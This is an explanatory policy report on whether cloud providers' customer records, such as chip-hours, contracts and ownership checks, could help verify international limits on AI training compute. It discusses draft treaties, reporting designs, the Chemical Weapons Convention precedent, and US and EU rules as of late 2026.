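# Cloud customer records as evidence for verifying international limits on AI training

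## What a limit on AI training is and why cloud records might help check it

A limit on AI training is a rule about how much computation may go into making a single AI model. States could adopt one through an agreement in which each promises either that nobody on its territory will run a training job above a stated size, or that it will declare every job that large. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no such agreement as of December 2026. Researchers have drafted treaties that contain a limit, but every draft has to deal with the problem of how one state would find out whether another was complying. Companies that rent out AI chips already keep records, for commercial reasons, of who rents them and for how long, and these records might serve as evidence.

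### Training runs, chips and rented computing

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot consists largely of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. A training run sets those numbers. Software feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. Nearly all of this computation is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a run is its total number of FLOP. A *training limit* is an agreed rule that prohibits training runs above a stated number of FLOP or requires them to be declared.

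FLOP counts appeal to treaty drafters because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because a run's size depends on physical things that people can count. A FLOP count is still a proxy for capability, since a better training method can produce the same ability with fewer operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, treats checking a limit and choosing the right one as separate problems. Even if a state proved that a model took fewer than X operations, somebody would still have to show that X was a sensible limit.

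Ordinary processors are far too slow for training on this scale. Developers use AI chips, which perform huge numbers of simple operations side by side, and they wire thousands of these chips together in data centers, buildings with the power, cooling and networking to keep them running. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2024 and 2025, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that developers often train in. Real jobs reach only part of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. The share they do reach is the *utilization*. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilization. The run then comes to

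10,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many developers rent their chips from a *compute provider*, a firm or body that makes AI chips available for others, or for its own divisions, to use. The provider would know every figure in that calculation except the utilization. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba run large businesses of this kind. Providers usually bill by the *chip-hour*, one AI chip allocated for one hour, and the run above would take 21.6 million chip-hours. Customers on that scale generally reserve capacity for months or years at a time, but the contract still specifies how many chips they get, of which kind, and for how long.

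A cloud provider collects a good deal of information about its customers in the normal course of business. To bill them, it keeps a name, an address, a means of payment and, for large accounts, a signed, negotiated contract. To allocate machines, it logs which chips were assigned to which account and when. Its engineers monitor the machines for faults and may see how hard the chips are working. The information a provider holds on one customer (identity, ownership, contract, billing and chip use) is the *customer record*. Ownership is often the weakest part of the record, because a provider can bill a shell company for years without learning who is behind it, unless a know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires the provider to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it.

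Cloud providers mostly cannot see what their customers are computing. Customers bring their own code and data and expect the provider not to access either. An hour of training a new model can look the same on an invoice as an hour of using an old one to answer the public's questions.

Governments already care who rents computing power. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company that cannot buy the chips may be able to rent them in a third country. In mid-November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access further, including to chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a restriction seems hard to apply without knowing who the customers are. Export controls use this information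 to determine whether a particular customer may have the chips, while a training limit would use it to help check how much computing any customer, including permitted ones, has put into one run.

### Declaring, checking and enforcing

Baker and colleagues define verification as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on. The *host state*, whose territory, firms or agencies are being examined, makes a declaration, such as a list of the large training runs of the past six months. The *verifier*, a foreign government or an international body, compares the declaration with whatever evidence it can get.

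How to respond when the two don't match is a separate, largely political decision about enforcement. Baker and colleagues are wary of tools that handle both checking and enforcement. As a safeguard, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Checks can also be useful when they don't directly detect a violation. A host state with something to hide may refuse to cooperate. According to the same paper, others can presume in nuclear non-proliferation that such a refusal points to a real violation, and an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. If a treaty required host states to produce customer records, a refusal to produce them would therefore be of some use in verification.

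Rivals might accept this sort of intrusion because a state that limits its own AI development while a competitor carries on loses ground and, with some dangers, barely reduces the risk. Baker and colleagues think a bad enough shock could lead even hostile powers to cooperate fairly quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did, but that they might cooperate only if each could check on the other. They also see a commercial benefit, because the United States might not need to ban chip sales to whole countries if it could verify how foreign buyers use its chips.

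### Declared and undeclared computing

The paper divides the verifier's job into two questions, each with two parts. It covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips for multiple months, which excludes small firms and most university labs. "Declared" means self-reported.

1. Are the declared uses what the host state says they are?
   - (A) Did the trained models and their outputs come about in the way the host state claims?
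   - (B) Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a safety test?
2. Are there large uses that nobody declared?
   - (A) Do the declarations account for everything that the known AI data centers did?
   - (B) Does anybody have a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could serve for a violation?

Establishing that a host state has disclosed all its computing sites doesn't establish that it is telling the truth about how they are used, or vice versa. The state could describe every declared training run truthfully and carry out another in an undisclosed bunker. It could also open every building to inspectors and lie about what the machines inside were doing.

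Customer records are most useful for known data centers. Suppose a verifier has established that a site holds 20,000 H100s, which could supply 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the provider's records account for 30 million of those, the other 13.2 million are *unaccounted compute*, meaning chip capacity that existed in the period but that no accepted record accounts for. At 40% utilization, that would be enough for a training run of about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips may have been idle or under repair, but the verifier now knows how large a hidden run the gap could contain and whether it is worth asking about. The chip count has to come from a source other than the provider's records, since a provider that omits a customer can also omit chips.

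For declared runs, cloud records are better at ruling out a violation than at proving one. Suppose the limit is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a customer's account shows 3 million H100-hours. Even at the peak speed given above, without a pause, those hours come to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the customer cannot have broken the limit with this account alone. A customer with 50 million chip-hours may have carried out one forbidden run or five permitted ones, or it may have trained nothing and served a chatbot to the public. The invoice would look much the same in each case. Clearing the small customer also depends on its having no second account with another provider under another name, so the identity and ownership entries matter as much as the hours.

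Customer records don't include whether a model passes a safety test. They also help little with hidden facilities, because a secret government site has no outside provider to keep records on it. The same is true of an *in-house cluster*, AI chips used by their own operator, even when the facility isn't hidden. Scattered chips are a partial exception. If a developer rented them from many providers, someone who could compare all the providers' records might notice that the customers had a common owner.

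Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, none of which relies on customer records. Three use hardware (security features inside the chips, network taps and sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviewed staff and intelligence agencies). Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements, and customer records probably belong in the same category. The reason to take customer records seriously anyway is that providers already keep them, whereas they expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until research on those layers makes substantial progress. However, the firm that keeps the records often answers to the government that the verifier wants to check.

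### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No US-China training limit is in force, and the reported outcomes of the two governments' autumn summits do not include one. The two governments do have a dialogue, which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. On September 20 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American side kept chip export controls, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen, out of the talks.

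Trump and Xi adopted the channel at their Washington summit a few days later. According to the White House fact sheet, the dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", or "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China confirmed the channel in its own statement (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Neither government has made clear which incidents would call for an alert or what an alert would contain, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time.

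Before the next summit, held in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The summit produced little that a verifier could use. Trump opposed global regulation that might stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent later announced that the two sides had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. As of November 28, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's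 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariffs.

Prospects for a wider agreement look no better while the US government objects to global rules in principle. China has been seeking other partners. In July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times.

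Nothing the United States and China have agreed so far would require anyone to count chips or produce an invoice. The alert channel depends on a government's willingness to report its own incidents. Talks about testing come a little closer to requiring such checks, because a rule on testing large models would be of limited use if a state could keep a large model secret. The export controls complicate any next step, because records that could help verify a limit on Chinese training runs could also help the United States find Chinese customers and cut them off. China would have reason to suspect that any request for records to verify a limit was meant to help enforce the export controls.

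## What the records would have to prove, and in how much detail

More detailed customer records are more useful for enforcing export controls, so a verifier who wanted China's cooperation would request only as much detail as the rule requires, which varies from rule to rule. A billing record could contradict the claim "No customer in this country used more than 7 million H100-hours last year," but an auditor would have nothing to look up to check "No dangerously large training runs."

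### Turning a rule into a checkable claim

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that can be checked. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, by Chinese and Western researchers, on November 24. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Customer records probably belong mainly with oversight, because a company would hand them to somebody with the authority to examine them. They could also play a part in the other two, if a provider proved something about its records mathematically without disclosing them, or if equipment in the data center confirmed the billed hours. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research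 and testing.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates checks on where chips are, who acquires or accesses them, and what those users do with them. Customer records provide the strongest evidence about who the users are and the weakest about what they do with the chips. But a training limit is a rule about use, so the verifier has to infer what it can about use from who had how many chips, and for how long.

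Suppose a treaty caps the computing used in any single training run. Verifiers would need each customer's chip-hours, with dates, totaled across every account the same owner controls. A small enough total rules out a run above the cap, but a large total doesn't prove that such a run took place. The records also can't show where a run ends. A developer could train a model to just below the cap, store it, and resume three months later under a new contract, and the invoices wouldn't show that both jobs involved the same model.

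A cap on a state's total training for the year requires less information about individuals. The verifier needs the total chip-hours that all providers sold, which doesn't depend on how many customers bought them. Since providers generally can't separate training from other uses, a treaty could cap all AI computing instead, but that would also restrict chatbots. The verifier might also count some hours twice, because some providers rent chips from other providers and then rent them out to customers. The treaty would have to specify whether a run that a customer carries out remotely counts toward the cap of the customer's country or that of the country where the chips are.

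If customers must declare training runs above a threshold, the verifier can compare each declaration with the customer's account, then look for large accounts with no declaration. A customer with a very large account and no declaration would need to explain what the computing was for, though they may have used it to run a chatbot rather than to train a model. If the treaty requires notice before a run starts, invoices arrive too late, and the contract in which the customer reserved the chips is more useful.

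A halt that stops training but lets existing models run is probably the hardest of these rules to check with records, because customers' bills might hardly change. If the halt means switching the chips off, bills should fall to zero, but a provider with a secret customer would also show no bills. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, argues that the technical tools aren't ready, so a pause agreed now would probably require switching off the data centers, with inspectors and satellites to check on them. Better verification tools could later allow the data centers to restart.

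Under all these rules, the verifier would need another way to find out what the chips were computing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes network taps combined with reruns of the declared work. Each side would supply computers it trusts for the reruns, and they would cross-check the results. This is much more intrusive than reading invoices, though invoices might help decide which customers warrant it.

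### The thresholds and registers in one draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The draft is strict because Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to prevent anyone from building AI far smarter than people until somebody knows how to do it safely.

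The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so the draft tries to prevent large modifications to them. A state must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it begins and supply the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, at the site, and either side can refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

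The draft defines a training run broadly as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This includes fine-tuning and large searches over training settings, so a series of small jobs on an invoice could all count as training. The lower ceiling for post-training partly closes the loophole of stopping a run and resuming it later. The definitions leave unclear whether several rounds of post-training on one model count toward a single total, but inspectors could refuse any round above 10²² FLOP.

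Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found other proposals for international agreements with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with "systemic risk", and a Biden-era US executive order set 10²⁶ for reporting. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²¹ FLOP takes about 700 H100-hours, or less than four days on one eight-chip server, while a run of 10²⁶ takes about 70 million H100-hours. A verifier would therefore need the records of small firms and university groups under the lowest threshold, but only those of the largest developers under the highest.

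Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may train models. Customer records would suit that rule fairly well because they identify users, and the rule permits only one user.

Scher and colleagues cover the chips in a separate article of their treaty. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s has to be in a facility that the state has declared. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state submits a register of these clusters, with their locations, the types and quantities of chips, serial numbers where available, and the connections between the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The 16-H100 limit fits the training thresholds because 16 H100s, using a fast 8-bit number format at 50% utilization, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same utilization,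 a thousand would need about 12 days, and 10,000 would need just over one day.

The register doesn't record who is renting the chips. Only the article on chip use might involve customers. It lists workload declarations by the cluster's operator as a possible method of verification, along with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. In a rented cluster the operator would normally be the compute provider, which would have to ask its customers what they were computing and pass on the answers. Customer records could provide a rough check on those answers, since a customer that declares a small run shouldn't have been billed for a large one.

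In the commentary, Scher and colleagues mention that a treaty body might build on the light-touch monitoring that cloud companies commonly do. Countries outside the treaty could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring, unless the members decided to ban this. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger data centers and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. A data-center operator would then keep records on chips that had previously been in-house.

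### National totals or individual customers

How much a government should hand over is still an open question. At one extreme, a state makes an *aggregate declaration*, which reports national totals and names no customers. Suppose any single run is capped at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two countries have five customers each, with every customer carrying out one run during the year. The figures below are invented and in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap is 10.

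| Customer | Country A | Country B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 | 25 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 |
| **National total** | **40** | **40** |

Both governments would truthfully report a total of 40, although Country A has complied and Country B has a run two and a half times the cap. Adding the number of customers to the declaration wouldn't help, because both countries have five. A total could rule out a violation only if it was below the cap, and that can happen only in states with very few chips. About 800 H100s running all year at 40% utilization would perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

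An aggregate declaration suits a cap on a state's yearly total, and the verifier can compare it with the country's stock of chips to look for unaccounted-for compute. It also reveals little about any one company. But it may not be much easier to produce than a list of customers, since the government still has to collect and add up the providers' figures.

A false total is also hard to catch, because it only has to be plausible. An invented customer, by contrast, needs a name, a contract and payments, any of which might conflict with something the verifier learns elsewhere. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by AI developers doesn't replace external oversight, and the same surely applies to self-reporting by governments.

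Customer-level records would expose Country B at once, provided they listed customer 1 as a single customer. They would also reveal who is training models, roughly what each company spends, and perhaps which customers work for the military. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the treaty's technical body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. If those files included customer records, the United States would see the name of every Chinese customer.

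*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats verification as a technical problem but acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions may hinder it before technical limits do. Customer-level reporting seems likely to run into these frictions early.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires both national totals and declarations about individual plant sites. Many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. Each member state reports how much thiodiglycol it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported nationally each year. It also declares each plant site that handles more than a set amount, which for thiodiglycol is one tonne a year, and gives the operator's name, the address, the quantities and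 the purposes. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the treaty, visit some of the larger sites.

Having both levels allows some cross-checking. If the declared plants account for much less than the national total, somebody can ask who handled the rest, although it may have been many small plants below the threshold. States also break down their imports and exports by partner country, so the same shipment should appear in two governments' declarations. A similar check might work for computing rented across borders. The country with the data centers would report the chip-hours sold to foreign firms, and the firms' home countries would report the chip-hours those firms bought.

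Looser rules apply to phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. The threshold for declaring a plant site is 30 tonnes, and the declaration gives production only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

The convention doesn't require anything like a customer record, though. A plant that sells thiodiglycol domestically has to report whether the buyers were other manufacturers or traders, but it doesn't have to name them. The closest equivalent for AI would be a list of data centers with each provider's name and the chip-hours it sold. If Countries A and B each had one large provider, that list wouldn't distinguish the two countries. Chemical inspectors can also measure what is in a plant's tanks, but a used chip-hour leaves no physical material to measure.

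The precedent is more encouraging about governments' willingness to impose this sort of reporting on private firms. Scher and colleagues note that the United States passed a law in 1998 to carry out the convention, and that Commerce Department regulations also bind American companies.

### Designs between totals and names

Size bands, like the ranges for phosgene, would carry over easily. Each state would report how many customers used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, how many used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and how many used more. In practice these would be bands of chip-hours, since that is what providers count. Country A would report five customers in the middle band, while Country B would report four there and one above, so the verifier would know to ask about the customer in the top band. The reports would not name customers, but with so few in the top band, a competitor could probably guess who they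 were.

Bands can miss a large customer that splits its use across accounts. If customer 1 spread its 25 units over three accounts of 9, 8 and 8, Country B would report seven customers in the middle band and none above it. This could happen without deceit if the developer rented from three providers and each counted its own customers. Bands also go out of date when thresholds change. Scholefield and colleagues cite proposals to review thresholds at least yearly, or as often as every couple of months. If the cap fell from 10 units to 5, the old bands couldn't show who was above it.

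Pseudonyms handle splitting better. Each customer would get one code, used at every provider and in every year, and the verifier would see the chip-hours for each code. It could then add the 9, 8 and 8 back together, as long as all three accounts carried the same code. Codes would therefore have to be assigned to ultimate owners rather than accounts, so the design depends on reliable ownership checks. A host state that issues the codes could also give two to a favored developer. Codes may not keep customers anonymous, either. If a customer used 50 million chip-hours in the months before a well-known company released a model, outsiders could probably work out who it was.

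Cryptography might let a state disclose even less. An analysis in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is valid, without revealing the data. A state could use a program that adds up the hours for each owner and prove that no owner had enough for a run above the cap. The proof would not establish that the records are accurate, so if the file listed customer 1 as three unrelated firms, the state could produce a valid proof of a misleading result.

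A treaty could instead require reports only on customers above a threshold, which would exempt most customers and keep the files small. This resembles an early step that Scher and colleagues describe, in which the United States and China notify each other of major training runs before they start. But a dishonest developer would know exactly what threshold to stay under, much as people break up cash deposits to avoid a bank's reporting limit.

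Setting the reporting threshold far below the cap makes this harder. With reporting at a hundredth of the cap, customer 1 would have to spread its run over at least 250 accounts. But that threshold is 10²³ FLOP, or about 70,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization, so anyone who rented an eight-chip server for a year would also be reported.

The least intrusive design would probably give totals first and details on request. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state up to ten days to answer another's request for clarification, and Scher and colleagues shorten this to five days in their draft. They also suggest that international inspectors could spot-check samples of chip-sales records instead of reviewing them all, and the same might work for customer records. Most files would then stay with the provider, and inspectors would still learn something if it refused to open one.

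The verifier would have difficulty knowing when to ask, because the totals for Countries A and B are identical and give it no reason to look at B. It would need a tip from elsewhere or a right to request records at random. Five days is also long enough for 10,000 H100s to carry out four runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, by Scher and colleagues' figures, and for a provider to rewrite its files. If the answer didn't satisfy the verifier, the draft would allow an inspection, but only by consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

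A treaty could combine several of these designs. The host state would report its totals and send the verifier the chip-hours of every owner above a low threshold, with codes in place of names. It would also deposit a *cryptographic commitment* to the full records, a short fingerprint that exposes any later change. The verifier could then pick some of the codes and ask to see the contracts and ownership documents behind them. Most customers would remain unnamed, and a provider couldn't alter a file undetected after learning that the verifier had picked it. The commitment wouldn't help if the provider had entered customer 1 as three firms from the start.

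## Which records national rules make providers keep

National law determines what cloud providers must ask their customers, so a provider that lists one customer as three firms may be lying, or it may never have asked who owned them. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union nor China requires cloud companies to report every large training run on their machines. A verifier that asked for records today would get ordinary business files, plus whatever a government had required for some other purpose, usually export control or cybersecurity.

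### What providers keep for their own purposes

Allison and Triolo point out in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024) that even with names, bills and chip logs on file, cloud companies know little about how a customer trains its models, how it tests them for safety, or whether anyone has broken into its systems. They expect providers to rely on customers to report much of this information.

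The billing figures are probably the most reliable part of the file, because two firms with opposed interests agree on them when the customer accepts the invoice. A customer billed $50 million has a strong incentive to check the hours, and the provider has a strong incentive not to undercount them. That protection disappears if the two belong to the same corporate group or both want to deceive a third party.

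Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing that each cloud customer receives, based on allocation logs, bills, usage metrics and, where a provider has them, readings of utilization and power draw. A company that rents out whole servers and leaves the software to the customer may not know how heavily the chips are used. It would still have electricity meters, since power is one of its largest costs, and network equipment that counts the data moving in and out. Avellar and Grunewald class these audits as novel, meaning nobody yet carries them out for export control.

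Tax and accounting laws generally make companies keep invoices for years, but a provider may delete machine logs after a few months to save storage. A verifier who asks in December about a training run that ended in January might therefore get the contract and bills, but not the logs that would show whether 10,000 chips had worked as a single cluster.

### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that compute providers could play in regulation. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store high-level information about the use of their machines, such as how much computing each customer used. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of their activities, such as whether a customer above a reporting threshold had filed its report. As enforcers, they would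 cut off customers who broke the rules. Governments already require something similar of airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as separate from record-keeping. A provider can hold a record for years without any official seeing it, so a record-keeping law doesn't by itself give a state anything to pass on to a treaty partner.

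They argue that a provider could tell what type of job a customer is running, such as large-scale training or running a finished model, and how much computing it has used, without reading the customer's code or data. The provider would use billing information and basic technical data on hardware use, most of which it already has. They write that these data likely allow providers to develop ways of classifying jobs, but they list robustness against evasion as an unsolved problem.

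Confidential computing protects data even while a machine is processing it. Heim and colleagues hope it will eventually let customers prove more detailed facts, such as what data went into a model, without revealing the rest.

One proposed definition of a compute provider includes companies that supply computing mainly to themselves, such as Meta, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. Governments have mostly written narrower rules.

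### The American plan to identify foreign customers

Many countries require banks to identify their clients to help prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the United States extend this duty to companies that provide AI computing. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips.

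The scheme would apply above a threshold of total operations, and providers could work out a customer's total from the chip-hours they bill. Providers would keep records and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would need staff to run it, and the United States would try to persuade other countries to adopt matching rules. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds, partly because a provider can see how much computing a customer is using and cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. They thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to keep similar records of their in-house computing, but left this for further research.

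Part of the US legal basis for these records dates from January 2021, when Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Hackers linked to Russia had recently entered US government networks in the SolarWinds breach, partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services. Allison and Triolo recount that work on the rules stalled early in the Biden administration amid industry opposition, then resumed with a focus on AI. In an October 2023 executive order, Biden told the department to require reports when foreigners used American clouds to train large models.

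The result was the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), issued that January. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to obtain:

- the customer's name, including every name under which a business operates;
- its address, the country under whose laws it is organized, and the places from which it would use the service;
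- the names of its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25%;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses that reach the account, with the date and time of each access.

The provider would have had to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. It would also have had to make sure foreign resellers of its services did the same.

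These fields would help identify a customer that splits its work among three firms, but only if one person controls all three and each firm says so. Five investors with 20% each would fall below the ownership threshold, leaving only the vaguer test of substantial control. Each provider would also keep its own files, and the proposal didn't create a shared register where someone could notice the same owner at two companies.

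Most of the identity files would have stayed with the providers, available to law enforcement on request. Each provider would have sent the department a yearly certification describing its procedures, with figures such as the number of customers and the number of foreign accounts whose holders it couldn't verify. If a treaty partner had asked the US government for customer files, the government would have had to collect them from the providers.

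The required identity file also has no entry for chip-hours. Usage appears only in a separate report on large training runs. A provider would have had to file this report within 15 days of a transaction that could lead to a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, or of learning about such a transaction. The report would have given the customer's identity and owners, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the chip model, and the precautions against theft of the trained model. Resellers would have reported to the provider, which would have passed the information on.

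This report resembles the declaration that a training limit would need, but it records a forecast. The provider would have had to correct a report that was inaccurate when filed, and the department could have asked for more information. However, the provider would not have been required to submit a final count when the run ended.

The proposal didn't set a numerical threshold either, and left the department to publish the technical conditions later. The 2023 order had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s. The 90-day run on 10,000 H100s described earlier, at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have fallen below that threshold and gone unreported.

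Some of the objections came from allies. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo, who reported the warning, thought such complaints were unlikely to derail the rule, which the department hoped to finish before the end of 2024.

It missed that date, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports. The identity checks also rest on an order he issued in 2021, so the department might still be able to adopt them. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and the department doesn't appear to have finalized it since.

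### How export controls reached rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, long held that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As of July 2026, the export rules still did not directly regulate cloud access, according to Avellar and Grunewald. BIS did have some indirect powers, such as attaching cloud restrictions to a chip license. Americans might also need a license to help train a model if they knew it would support military intelligence in a country under a US arms embargo.

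Their description went out of date on November 19, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centers and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. The duty continues after delivery, so a data center that later takes on a large Chinese customer will need a license. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users.

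"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data center or across several that work as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would take about 39 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and just over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Data center operators watching for this threshold would therefore notice most customers who could break a 10²⁵ FLOP limit, but could miss violations of the draft treaty's lower limit.

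The threshold measures capacity at a site, so a customer could stay below it by renting 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centers, although training one model across them would be harder. The ownership checks are probably the more valuable part of the rule for a verifier, since they should produce a record of who owns each large customer.

BIS describes the targets as overseas data centers, and the license requirement applies to the export or transfer of chips, so it seems to leave out a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered such a company. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access when that access threatens national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It was still awaiting enactment on November 12, when International Business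 Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity abroad. A milder bill introduced in June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

American chip export licenses can also lead data centers in China to keep customer records. In January 2026 the United States began considering sales of some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. The terms in the Federal Register (2026) require the recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips.

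Foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance (Data Center Validated End Users) must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS could compare these with license applications and export filings, although Avellar and Grunewald point out that those filings show cumulative shipments rather than what is in the building now. An inventory would help a verifier find unaccounted compute more than another list of customer names would.

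China already had reason to distrust records made for export control, and the authorship of the November rule is unlikely to reduce that distrust. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the National Security Council and the Treasury Department. The Treasury has also been negotiating with China about AI incidents.

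### Developers report in Europe, and public services file in China

The EU's AI Act puts the main reporting duty on developers, which it calls "providers". The developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also keep technical documentation that includes the training time and the computing used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties have applied since August 2025.

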